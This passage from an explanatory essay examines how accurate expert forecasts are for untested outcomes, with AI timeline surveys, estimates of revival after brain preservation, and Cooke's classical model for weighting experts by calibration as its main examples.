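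Experts did no better on experiments close to their own research. Their Brier score on significance (lower is better) was 0.61 for those experiments and 0.52 for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. On the three experiments that novices also forecast, the experts scored 0.43 and the novices 0.51. More confident experts tended to make worse forecasts. The most cited experts did better, but all five experiments failed, so anyone who was pessimistic for any reason would have scored well. It's impossible to tell from these results whether the most cited experts could have picked out experiments that would work.

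Studies in other fields had mixed results. Economists' forecasts of which experiments would replicate were related to the outcomes and were more accurate than a betting market on the same experiments. Psychologists' forecasts showed no clear relation to the outcomes and were less accurate than a similar market.

Some of the failed attempts to repeat the cancer experiments may be only weak evidence about the original discoveries. The teams repeating the experiments had trouble getting the original materials and instructions, and two of the repeat experiments were impossible to interpret. The forecasters may have trusted the original reports too much, or they may have underestimated how hard it is for another laboratory to follow the same method. The two mistakes have similar consequences for someone judging whether a new technique will work in ordinary hospitals, because those hospitals will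 also have to make it work without its inventors.

### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can't easily stage a breakthrough to see how experts respond, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after one survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues and about a year before the next. Between those surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. In the previous six years, it had moved only from 2061 to 2060.

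Forecasts of narrower abilities changed much less. The expected dates for the 32 specific tasks common to the surveys, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Researchers expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move, but the drop from 38 years to 24 is still much larger in proportion.

The distinction between the strength and weight of evidence may explain this. From 2016 to 2022, AI systems improved steadily on many tests that few people outside the field followed. This evidence had a lot of weight but little strength. Anyone could try ChatGPT, and it impressed people immediately. If the researchers had neglected the steady improvement, they would have been slow to revise their dates before 2022 and quick to do so afterwards.

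The 2023 respondents may also simply have been right to change their minds, since GPT-4 and several competing systems appeared that year and gave them a lot of new evidence. They were still too cautious about mathematics, where they expected AI to need another 27 years to solve something like a Millennium problem, so ChatGPT had not made them overestimate progress in that field.

Comparing the two surveys can't separate these explanations, partly because the respondents were mostly different people. In 2023 Grace and colleagues invited authors from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, although they found that this had no notable effect on opinions. Between the surveys, researchers had also read open letters about the dangers of AI and watched governments begin to discuss regulation. Either could have affected their answers without giving them new information about the technology.

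### The same people nine months later

Asking the same people twice removes one of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the expert panel LEAP answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. Panellists gave probabilities for how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

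| Group | Average level expected, summer 2025 | Average level expected, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The average change was equivalent to an expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "like credit cards" to "like electricity". That is a modest revision for nine months of rapid progress, but the share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

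Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages hide. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but others may have forgotten their earlier answer and answered a hard question differently the second time. The institute could find out how much of this movement was noise by asking some panellists again after two uneventful weeks. If 10% raised their forecast by more than one level and 10% lowered it by more than one, most of the individual changes over nine months would mean very little, even if the small average rise was real.

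The superforecasters changed their estimates about twice as much as the experts did, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. The first round took place after the 2022 tournament, in which the two groups had differed widely on AI, so something was bringing at least some of their expectations closer together.

### Supposing that AI has an ability

Researchers can study how experts would respond to new evidence by asking them to imagine it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists in biological risk how likely people were to cause a major epidemic. It then asked them to suppose that AI systems had gained particular abilities, such as solving laboratory problems as well as a team of expert virologists. Their estimates rose considerably. Most of the experts expected AI to be years away from matching the virologists, but tests indicated that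 an existing model already did.

Questions like these separate two beliefs that a single estimate combines. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has a certain ability this year. She puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 5% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. If she then learns that AI already has the ability, her estimate should rise to 5%, even if she has learned nothing new about epidemics.

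If she says 2% instead, she may have answered one of the earlier questions carelessly, or she may have learned facts about the existing ability that she couldn't consider when she only imagined it. For example, the company might block dangerous requests, or the ability might have been available for six months without anyone misusing it. Either would be a fair reason to give an estimate below 5%.

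Her first estimate of 1.8% would look like a forecast, but much of it rested on a mistake about what the technique can already do. Such mistakes are among the easiest to correct. Before asking experts about an untested outcome, a researcher can ask them what they think the technique can do now, and then tell them what it actually can do.

Asking experts to suppose an ability may also bias their estimates upward, because the question describes one route to disaster in detail. Support theory predicts that this makes disaster seem more likely even to experts who had already considered that route. A fair comparison would ask another group to suppose a new defence, such as faster vaccine production, described in as much detail.

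### Months of argument

Participants in the 2022 tournament received each other's arguments instead of news, and could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds between June and October. The experts' median estimate of the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 9%.

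Participants argued in written comment threads, often with people they knew only by username, and several blamed this format in comments under the announcement. One said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another would have liked to set up calls to find out where a disagreement came from. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer experts to persuade by the end.

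Better conversations might have helped, but a more basic obstacle was that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 questions about the nearer future while disagreeing about extinction. Neither side could therefore change the other's mind by pointing out a missed fact about the next few years. If they had already heard the main arguments about the longer term, hearing them again gave them little reason to change their estimates.

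The experts and superforecasters did learn that other intelligent people disagreed with them, which is also evidence. How much it should count depends on how the other group reached its view. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A superforecaster could reasonably suspect that many of the experts had entered the field because they already worried about extinction. An expert could reply that the superforecasters had made their reputations on questions that resolved within two years. Each would then have a reason to discount the other's opinion.

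The LEAP panellists moved closer together in nine months without trying to persuade each other. They and the tournament participants answered different questions, and importance by 2040 is easier to agree about than extinction by 2100, so the comparison doesn't show that events always work better than arguments. But the tournament suggests that having experts discuss their estimates, at least in a comment thread, won't reliably lead them to agree on a probability for an outcome that nobody can observe for decades.

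### What background text does to an estimate

Surveys about unfamiliar techniques, including brain preservation, often start with background text. Suppose the text says that surgeons have restored the sight of two blind pigs with a new implant, and experts then estimate the chance that the implant will work in people. Their estimates may rise for three reasons. Some experts may learn of the result from the text. Others may already know about it but find it easier to imagine a patient seeing again after being reminded. Others may take the mention of the pigs as a sign that the researchers want a high estimate.

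Only the first is a good reason to change an estimate, and even then the text can mislead by omission. The text would still be true if the implant had failed in eight other pigs. Telling people that they are seeing only one side doesn't fully correct for this. In experiments on legal disputes, people who heard only one side's arguments leaned towards that side even though they knew what they were missing, and they were more confident than people who heard both.

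Asking respondents to think of objections may work better. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people choose an answer to a question and then write a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing reasons against it improved the match between confidence and accuracy. People had presumably already thought of reasons in favour when they chose their answer, so a background text that adds more may do little for calibration.

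To separate the three effects, a researcher could divide experts at random into six groups.

| Two groups to compare | Effect that a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| The question alone, or with a balanced list of successes and failures | Information |
| The list with a story of how the technique succeeds, or with a story of how it fails, neither containing new facts | Ease of imagining |
| The list under the name of a group that supports the technique, or under the name of a group that doubts it | A signal of the wanted answer |

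A story of success could also work as a signal, so the researchers should tell both story groups that a coin toss decided which story they would read. A quiz before the survey would show which experts already knew the facts on the list. If the list works by informing people, those experts should hardly change their estimates. The named groups are harder to handle. An expert might distrust a list from supporters and lower her estimate, which would hide any wish to please them. It would help to ask her afterwards what answer she thought the researchers wanted.

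Even an unambiguous result would show only why the estimates changed, not whether they became more accurate. To test accuracy, the researcher could repeat the experiment with several techniques whose outcomes are known but obscure, using only facts that were available before each outcome. Informative text should improve the Brier score across these techniques, while a vivid story should help only when it happens to suggest the outcome that occurred.

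The main practical difficulty is finding enough experts. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, each group needs about 100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 400 for a 5-point difference. Six groups would require 600 or 2,400 experts, more than many new fields have. Fewer would be needed if each expert judged several techniques, with a different kind of text for each, because one person could then contribute to several of the comparisons.

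## What do expert estimates for brain preservation show?

Revival after brain preservation is an extreme case of an untested outcome, because even supporters don't expect a result for decades. Soon after a patient's heart stops, a team pumps preserving chemicals through the brain's blood vessels and then stores the brain in the cold. They hope a later technology can use the preserved structure to revive the patient. No one has revived any of the several hundred people preserved so far.

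Some of the chemicals, aldehydes such as formaldehyde, link proteins together, which holds the parts of each cell in place. Others, called cryoprotectants, let tissue turn glassy at very low temperatures instead of filling with ice. A method that uses both, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, won two prizes from the non-profit Brain Preservation Foundation for keeping the connections between neurons traceable in samples from all over a rabbit's brain (2016) and a pig's (2018). McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, note that nobody had yet shown the same for a whole human brain.

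Current technology can't undo what aldehydes do to proteins, so nobody can revive the rabbit and test its memory. Experts have to reason from what they know about memory. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients routinely recover with their memories after half an hour in this state. Long-term memories must therefore have some lasting physical form, but neuroscientists don't know exactly what it is. Chilled neurons can lose the tiny spines through which they receive signals and regrow them on warming, so memories may not depend on the spines alone. If memories depend on something that the chemicals destroy, a brain could look perfectly preserved under the microscope and still have lost them.

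### The neuroscientists' answers

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports survey responses from 312 neuroscientists, collected between August and October 2024. Of the respondents, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, or on closely related topics, and the other 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. While 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons, only 45.6% agreed that someone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain.

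The neuroscientists then gave three probabilities. The table sets them beside the physicians' estimate from a year later.

| Who answered | What they had to assume | What they had to judge | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | A laboratory animal's brain, successfully preserved and kept indefinitely | Whether someone could in theory decode some of its memories | 41% |
| Neuroscientists | A detailed map of an animal's brain, and recordings of brain activity from other animals of its species | Whether someone could in theory build a digital copy that remembers what the animal did | 40% |
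| Neuroscientists | A complete map of an animal's brain, and recordings from its own brain cells | The same | 62% |
| Physicians | A patient preserved within minutes, whose brain looks intact down to the synapses | Whether enough information remains that revival may be possible, even in the distant future | 25.5% |

All four questions set generous conditions for a yes. The decoding question was whether the brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". One remembered route through a maze would be enough, even if nobody ever built a machine that could read it.

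The digital copy is called a whole brain emulation. The rise from 40% to 62% seems to measure how much it would help to record the animal's own brain activity before preserving it, but the two questions also differ in the map they assume. The 62% question assumes a map "captured at or below the critical scale", which means in as much detail as memories require. The 40% question assumes only a detailed map of the kind that preservation might provide. Some of the 22-point rise may come from people who had doubted that the map would be detailed enough and thought the recordings mattered little.

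Answers about decoding clustered around 10% and around 75%, so relatively few neuroscientists gave an estimate near the 41% median. When answers split this way, the median also depends heavily on how many people from each cluster reply. The conference group's median was 50%, and adding the engram specialists, about one respondent in nine, lowered it to 41%.

The specialists' median was 30%. The difference from 50% was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but only 25 specialists finished the survey, and a real difference of 20 points could easily go undetected in a group that small. The published summary is correct that expertise did not significantly influence these views, but that result isn't evidence that specialists and other neuroscientists agree. Better evidence of agreement is that respondents' ratings of their own expertise in memory had almost no relation to their estimates.

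The researchers also asked participants to guess what other neuroscientists would say. Those who gave higher estimates themselves tended to expect higher estimates from their colleagues, with a rank correlation of 0.76. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put people in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) This is partly sensible, since your own opinion is some evidence of what people with the same training think. But they were all guessing about the same colleagues, so the high and low guesses can't both have been right. A patient who asks one neuroscientist what the field thinks will probably hear mostly that neuroscientist's own view.

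### The physicians' answers

The 334 physicians estimated the probability that "a significant amount of the neurally-encoded information" behind memory and personality remained, "such that it may be technologically possible to revive this patient". This adds a second layer of uncertainty, because the estimate is already a probability and "may" weakens the claim further. A physician who takes "may" literally could give a high answer while thinking that revival will almost certainly never happen.

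The physicians also answered a vaguer question, about whether preservation could potentially allow "some form of revival". This seemed somewhat or very plausible to 27.9% and somewhat or very implausible to 47.0%, and the rest were neutral. That fits the median estimate of 25.5% fairly well, because many people would call a one-in-four chance somewhat implausible. The rank correlation between the two answers was 0.45, which is fairly low for two questions about nearly the same thing, though Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues take it as a sign of internal consistency. Many physicians had probably never thought about the subject and were forming their opinions as they answered.

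Physicians who were more familiar with preservation gave higher estimates, with a rank correlation of 0.26. The researchers suggest that learning about the science may make people more confident, or that people who already like the idea may read more about it. In a press statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*, Zeleznikow-Johnston leaned towards the first explanation, suggesting that physicians' hesitancy may come from "simple unfamiliarity" with the science. The neuroscientist survey gives little support to this explanation, because respondents' self-rated expertise in preservation was almost uncorrelated with their decoding estimates (−0.01).

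Gizmodo also reports that the neurosurgeons' median was 72%, but the published paper gives medians of roughly 20% to 30% across specialties and states that the groups were too small to compare. The 72% figure is best ignored until someone explains the discrepancy.

### Do the neuroscientists contradict themselves?

Emulating an animal with all its memories should require more information than decoding a few of them, so no respondent should give emulation the higher probability. If every respondent had followed this rule, the median for emulation could not be higher than the median for decoding. The reported medians, 40% for emulation and 41% for decoding, are consistent with this rule.

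But passing this test proves very little. Suppose one respondent puts decoding at 10% and emulation at 40%, a second puts them at 41% and 75%, and a third at 75% and 10%. Their medians are also 41% and 40%, even though the first two respondents have broken the rule.

The correlation between the two sets of answers is more informative. It was 0.52, so some of the neuroscientists almost certainly thought that a full emulation was more likely than decoding some memories. If everyone followed the rule and the two medians were equal, the people in the lower half of the group on decoding would also have to give low answers on emulation, and they would fill the lower half there too. Everyone would then be in the same half on both questions. The rank correlation would be 0.75 if the order within each half were random, and 0.5 even if it were perfectly reversed.

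People who rated emulation as more likely than decoding may have had a reason. The emulation question assumes that recordings from other animals of the same species are available, and the decoding question doesn't mention any. Someone who thinks a map of the brain is unreadable until you know how each type of cell behaves could reasonably give emulation the higher probability. It's hard to think of another good reason, because a working emulation would itself be a way to decode memories. You could put the emulated mouse in an emulated maze and watch where it turns. The individual answers are public, so anyone could count how many people rated emulation as more likely.

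Another pair of medians looks less consistent. The neuroscientists gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a human brain. The medians were 2075, 2125 and 2200. (The only later option was "never", so some of those who chose 2200 probably meant a later date.) At least half of the neuroscientists were therefore 90% confident that a human emulation would exist eventually. Yet their median estimate was only 62% for the chance that an animal could be emulated, even in theory, from a complete map and recordings of its own cells.

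Here the harder outcome has the higher median. Consistent respondents could produce this result only if some of them expect engineers to emulate human brains from something other than maps and recordings. The answer format is a likelier explanation. AI researchers who named years sounded more optimistic than those who gave probabilities, and someone who has just been asked for the year by which an outcome is 90% likely may forget to allow for the chance that it is impossible.

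### Why did physicians give a lower figure?

In his post *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston attributes the gap between the neuroscientists' 40% and the doctors' 25.5% to the questions rather than to disagreement between the two groups, since the neuroscientists "weren't being directly asked about revival".

Either explanation could account for the whole 14.5-point gap. The same neuroscientists' estimate rose 22 points, from 40% to 62%, when the assumptions changed. Two groups of neuroscientists who answered an identical question differed by 20 points, though that difference could be chance. The engram specialists' estimate of 30% was much closer to the physicians' than to the other neuroscientists'.

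The surveys also gave respondents different information about the preservation, which should have raised the physicians' figure. The physicians could assume scans and biopsies had shown that the synapses and the positions of key biomolecules were intact, while the neuroscientists judging the decoding question were told only that the preservation had succeeded. On the other hand, the physicians were considering a human patient and the neuroscientists a laboratory animal. The two groups also read different background text, which can itself change estimates. Nobody can say how much of the gap is due to profession without asking both groups both questions.

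A third group is people who work in brain preservation. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 22 of these practitioners, mostly researchers, between April and June 2025. The survey used the same wording as the neuroscientists' question about the basis of memory, and 81% of the practitioners agreed that it lies mainly in the connections between neurons, compared with 70.5% of the neuroscientists. The two groups seem to have fairly similar views of memory, although 22 people are too few to be sure.

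The practitioners and physicians disagree, however, about what can be inferred from an intact brain. Of the 21 practitioners who answered, 17 said that traceable connections in enough samples would make them more than 95% confident that most long-term memories had survived. The other four said that no measurement of this kind could convince them. For a patient with very similar evidence, the physicians' median estimate was 25.5%. Some of that difference arises because the physicians' question also involved revival. Some must also come from who chooses to work in brain preservation, and the researchers expect practitioners to be more optimistic than other scientists.

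### From an ideal brain to a real patient

The neuroscientists' figures are about what a successful preservation would make possible in theory, and the physicians' figure is about a patient whose preservation went as well as it could. None of these figures is anyone's actual chance of being revived. Preservation can go worse when a patient dies at night or far from the nearest team.

McKenzie and colleagues asked the practitioners to imagine that they, or someone they knew who had signed up, died within the next month. The practitioners estimated the chance that each of 11 problems would, by itself, destroy any prospect of revival if everything else went well.

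| Problem | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Even ideal preservation is inadequate | 38% |
| Death too far from the preservation team | 36% |
| The team carries out the procedure badly | 35% |
| Nobody notices the death soon enough | 34% |
| The organisation storing the brain fails | 33% |
| Humanity dies out | 32% |
| Brain damage before death | 27% |
| Nobody develops a revival method, though one is possible | 26% |
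| An autopsy or investigation causes a delay | 25% |
| The process of dying does too much damage | 22% |
| Technological civilisation collapses | 22% |

These estimates come from people who mostly believe in preservation enough to work on it. The top row alone caps their average chance of revival at 62%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding all 11 problems gives about 2%, but that is too low, as the same calculation was for McKenzie's six conditions. The practitioners' answers therefore leave a very wide range for a real person's chance of revival. The survey questions left out most of these problems, since the neuroscientists and physicians had to consider little beyond the top row.

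The probability for a real patient could be much lower than for the ideal case. Suppose a physician who gives 25.5% in the ideal case thinks that one patient in three is preserved that well and that the others have no chance. If the information survives, she gives even odds that someone will develop a revival method and use it on this patient. Her estimate for a real patient should then be about 4%. The one-in-three and even-odds figures are invented, and readers can substitute their own, but an estimate for a real patient requires both.

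Supporters have drawn the same distinction. Years before the surveys, the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks criticised preservation in *MIT Technology Review*. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth, who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, asked him not to confuse the services of a company that Hayworth called "highly-suspect" with "what is possible in principle". The surveys are about what is possible in principle, so a high estimate in them is not an endorsement of any company's service.

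People tend to leave out the conditions when they repeat the numbers. A forum post about the neuroscientist survey is titled *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, though its text mentions that a person may die in a way that prevents good preservation. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reported the 40% as the chance that we might one day emulate a human brain. The question was about an already preserved and mapped animal brain, and most respondents put the chance of human emulation much higher than 40%.

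The researchers have also described their own figures imprecisely. In the physician paper, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues refer at one point to a "probability estimate of 25.5% revival success", although no physician estimated the chance that a revival would succeed. Their comparison with resuscitation can lead readers to the same mistake, because the resuscitation rate covers real patients, including all those whom help reached too late. A fair comparison would need the physicians' estimate for real preservation patients, which nobody asked them to give.

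Emulating a brain may also not amount to reviving the person. The neuroscientists judged whether a copy would behave like the original animal. As Zeleznikow-Johnston points out in his post, nobody asked them whether it would be conscious or count as the same individual. The practitioners expect emulation to arrive before other revival methods, but they were divided over whether it would really be revival. Someone who thinks a copy would not be the original person could accept the 40% estimate and still give emulation no chance of saving a patient.

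### Who answered, and who asked

Only 12.1% of the engram specialists and 7.3% of the other neuroscientists with working email addresses replied. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues respond that the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so supporters of preservation had no special reason to take part, which is a good answer to the most obvious worry. They also point out that about three quarters of those who started the survey finished it. This is less reassuring, because the quarter who dropped out may have included people who found the questions silly. The researchers found no significant differences in age or education between people who finished and people who left after the opening questions, but neither is a good predictor of someone's opinion of brain preservation. Because the estimates fell into two widely separated groups, losing a few dozen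 sceptics could have raised the median a lot.

The physician survey has the opposite weakness. Its invitation was titled "Understanding your thoughts on preservation procedures post declaration of death", so physicians knew the subject before they accepted. The researchers recruited them through Sermo, an online platform that pays verified doctors to take surveys, and closed the survey after three days, once they had enough participants. They rejected 41 physicians who finished in under three minutes. This cutoff was lenient, since it allowed an average of six seconds for each of the 30 questions.

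All three researchers have ties to the field. In the preprint of the neuroscientist survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that McKenzie works for a preservation organisation and that Kendziorra runs another, Tomorrow Biostasis, and owns shares in it. Kendziorra also sat on the board of CryoDAO, the association that paid for the survey. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of preservation and advises the Brain Preservation Foundation. In his post, he calls himself "not a dispassionate scientist" and says he was hoping for results like these.

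Such interests can affect which questions get asked, what the background text includes and which number goes in the headline, though not what respondents typed. Neither paper reports a randomised test of different wordings, which would have shown how much this mattered. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of question order or of people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests. They argue that such agreement can't have dominated, because the physicians' estimate was fairly low and many of them opposed some of the proposals. But an estimate of 25.5% could still be heavily inflated. If physicians would have said 8% in response to a sceptic's questionnaire, the wording would have roughly tripled their estimate.

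Publishing the questions and the individual answers is a better defence. Zeleznikow-Johnston has asked critics to "run the study again and show me I'm wrong", and concedes that the wording may have been biased or Sermo may attract unusually optimistic doctors. He predicts that the results will hold up, and that the same survey would produce higher estimates in five or ten years because the science will improve and doctors will get used to the idea. Of these two reasons, only the improvement in the science would suggest that preserved patients have a better chance.

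## How can estimates be tested or improved before the outcome is known?

Nobody will be able to score the physicians' 25.5% estimate for decades. Until then, researchers can test experts on other questions that have answers and collect the estimates in ways that expose mistakes.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known test at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. He called it the classical model because it treats each expert like a hypothesis in a classical statistical test.

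The experts first answer seed questions from their own field. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food poisoning. US inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and 48 experts estimated how many samples were positive. (The answer was 200.)

For each question, the expert gives three numbers, her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, an even chance of being below the middle one (her median), and a 5% chance of being above the highest. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across the questions.

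The researcher counts how many true values fell in each interval and measures how far the shares *s* are from those targets. For *n* seed questions:

D = 2n × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

D is twice the number of questions multiplied by a sum over the intervals. Each interval adds its share times the logarithm of the share's ratio to its target, and an empty interval adds nothing. D is zero if the shares match the targets exactly, and it grows as the shares move away from the targets.

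The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would, by chance, get a D at least as large as the expert's. It is calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A higher score is better, unlike with the Brier score, and a score below 0.05 usually counts as a failure. The table shows three experts who each answered ten seed questions.

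| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

These counts come from *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), which warns against reading much into the difference between A's and B's scores. In the paper's example, A and B gave identical answers except that four of B's medians were exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so B's exact medians lowered her score. C clearly fails, because her ranges missed six of the ten true values. But with only ten questions, the test is lenient. An expert whose 90% ranges missed four true values, two above and two below, would still score 0.10.

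Experts could also pass by giving very wide ranges. If all ten true values fell inside an expert's ranges, five on each side of her medians, her calibration score would be 0.55 even if the ranges were too wide to be useful. The classical model therefore also scores informativeness, which is how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with a flat distribution over all the plausible values. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentile estimates of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55 for informativeness. Halving the range, to 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to 1.14.

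An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her informativeness. Suppose A, B and C have informativeness scores of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4. A then gets 51% of the weight, B 49% and C less than 1%, although C's ranges were the narrowest. The researcher uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the question of interest. The researcher can also give no weight to experts below a chosen calibration score. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, notes that choosing the cut-off that gives the best combined score typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

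This procedure works for quantities, but the physicians gave the probability of a single yes-or-no outcome. Hanea and Nane mention a version for yes-or-no questions. It needs many more seed questions, and researchers have rarely used it. Asking for the year of the first revival would turn the outcome into a quantity, but there is no such year if revival never happens.

### How many experts pass?

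Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the calibration test by scoring below 0.05, as did 73% of the 322 experts in an older collection. If all the experts had been perfectly calibrated, only about 5% would have failed.

Averaging the experts' distributions helps a great deal. The equal-weight average scored below 0.05 in only three of the 58 studies that Cooke lists. When experts disagree, their averaged distribution is wider than most of the individual ones, which corrects for ranges that are too narrow.

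Cooke and colleagues tested whether unequal weights do better still. They weighted experts by their performance on about 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the combined forecasts on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

The weighted forecasts scored higher overall because they were more informative. Their average calibration score was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but both are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. With ten seed questions, though, each test used only two, which is too few to detect most bad calibration. Success was also measured by the classical model's own score, the product of calibration and informativeness. Someone who cares more about avoiding surprises than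 about narrow ranges could reasonably prefer equal weights.

The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of how melting ice sheets will affect sea level had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using only 13 questions at a time, seven of the experts got all the weight with some sets of 13 and none with others.

Much of the benefit can be had without weighting experts by performance, by averaging their whole distributions equally and taking the median of the result. Many people instead average the experts' best guesses. Across the 49 studies, averaging medians typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecasts and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted distributions. In the salmonella example, the average of the 48 medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to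 the true value of 200. Cooke (2026) gives a likely reason in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*. A few best guesses are wildly wrong, and averages of such numbers may never stabilize, however many experts take part.

### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

The main objection to the classical model is that people who do well on seed questions may be no better at judging an untried technique. Testing the weights on seed questions that were left out when the weights were calculated doesn't answer this objection, because those questions come from the same set. Cooke and colleagues concede that their result might not extend to the questions of interest.

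General-knowledge questions are unsuitable as seed questions. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, report that performance on them doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. They want the people who will use the forecast to judge whether the seed questions are relevant. If no relevant ones exist, they recommend dropping performance weights in favor of something more modest, such as a survey of the range of opinion.

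Hanea and Nane describe a case in which researchers found seed questions close to an untested outcome. The researchers wanted to know how a parasite would affect a species of oyster, but no data existed on that combination. They asked instead about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Brain preservation has no comparisons this close. A researcher could ask neuroscientists how many synapses will be visible in the next preserved brain, but a good answer would show knowledge of preservation methods, not good judgement about whether visible synapses mean that the memories have survived.

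There is good evidence that some experts are better than others on seed questions. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. But in 42 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in most of the shuffled panels.

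But weighting can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined where the true values fell in the ice-sheet experts' distributions. On one seed question, the true value was at or above the 95th percentile for 18 of the 20 experts. Overall, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

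The 2% figure understates how much the experts differed. It measures only whether some experts' numbers were generally too high or too low, so an overconfident expert who missed equally often in both directions would look the same as a well-calibrated one. The 55% figure is more worrying for untested outcomes because it means that experts tended to be wrong together.

The 2022 tournament partly tests the objection. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so giving more weight to accurate forecasters would have changed the long-range estimates little.

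But this doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody knows yet which long-range estimates were accurate. A real relationship between accuracy and opinions could also have gone unnoticed. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and lower risk estimates were 0.3, but three quarters of the variation in short-range scores were luck, the measured correlation would be about 0.15. With 169 participants, a correlation that small would be statistically significant only about half the time.

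The institute will have a better test after 2030, because it can then check whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, though eight years is still much shorter than the time to 2100.

### Structured elicitation in health care

Health services often have to decide whether to pay for a treatment before there is enough evidence about its effects, and experts fill many of the gaps. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Healthcare Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes a review in which 23 of 25 company submissions to NICE, which advises the health service in England, relied on expert judgement.

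The Sheffield Elicitation Framework is one of the best-known procedures for collecting expert judgements. The experts read a summary of the evidence, and each privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values and a median. A facilitator then shows everyone's answers to the group. The experts discuss their differences and agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them. Asking for the two limits and the median separately is supposed to stop people from fixing on a narrow range of possibilities.

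Bojke and colleagues were not convinced that experts should aim for consensus, because this can hide real disagreement. Their own reference protocol, published in 2021, has roughly these steps:

1. Choose quantities that experts could observe, such as the share of patients who recover, and avoid complicated ones such as odds ratios.
2. Recruit about five to ten experts who know the subject and hold a range of views, and record their conflicts of interest.
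3. Try out the questions on a few people, then train the experts to express uncertainty.
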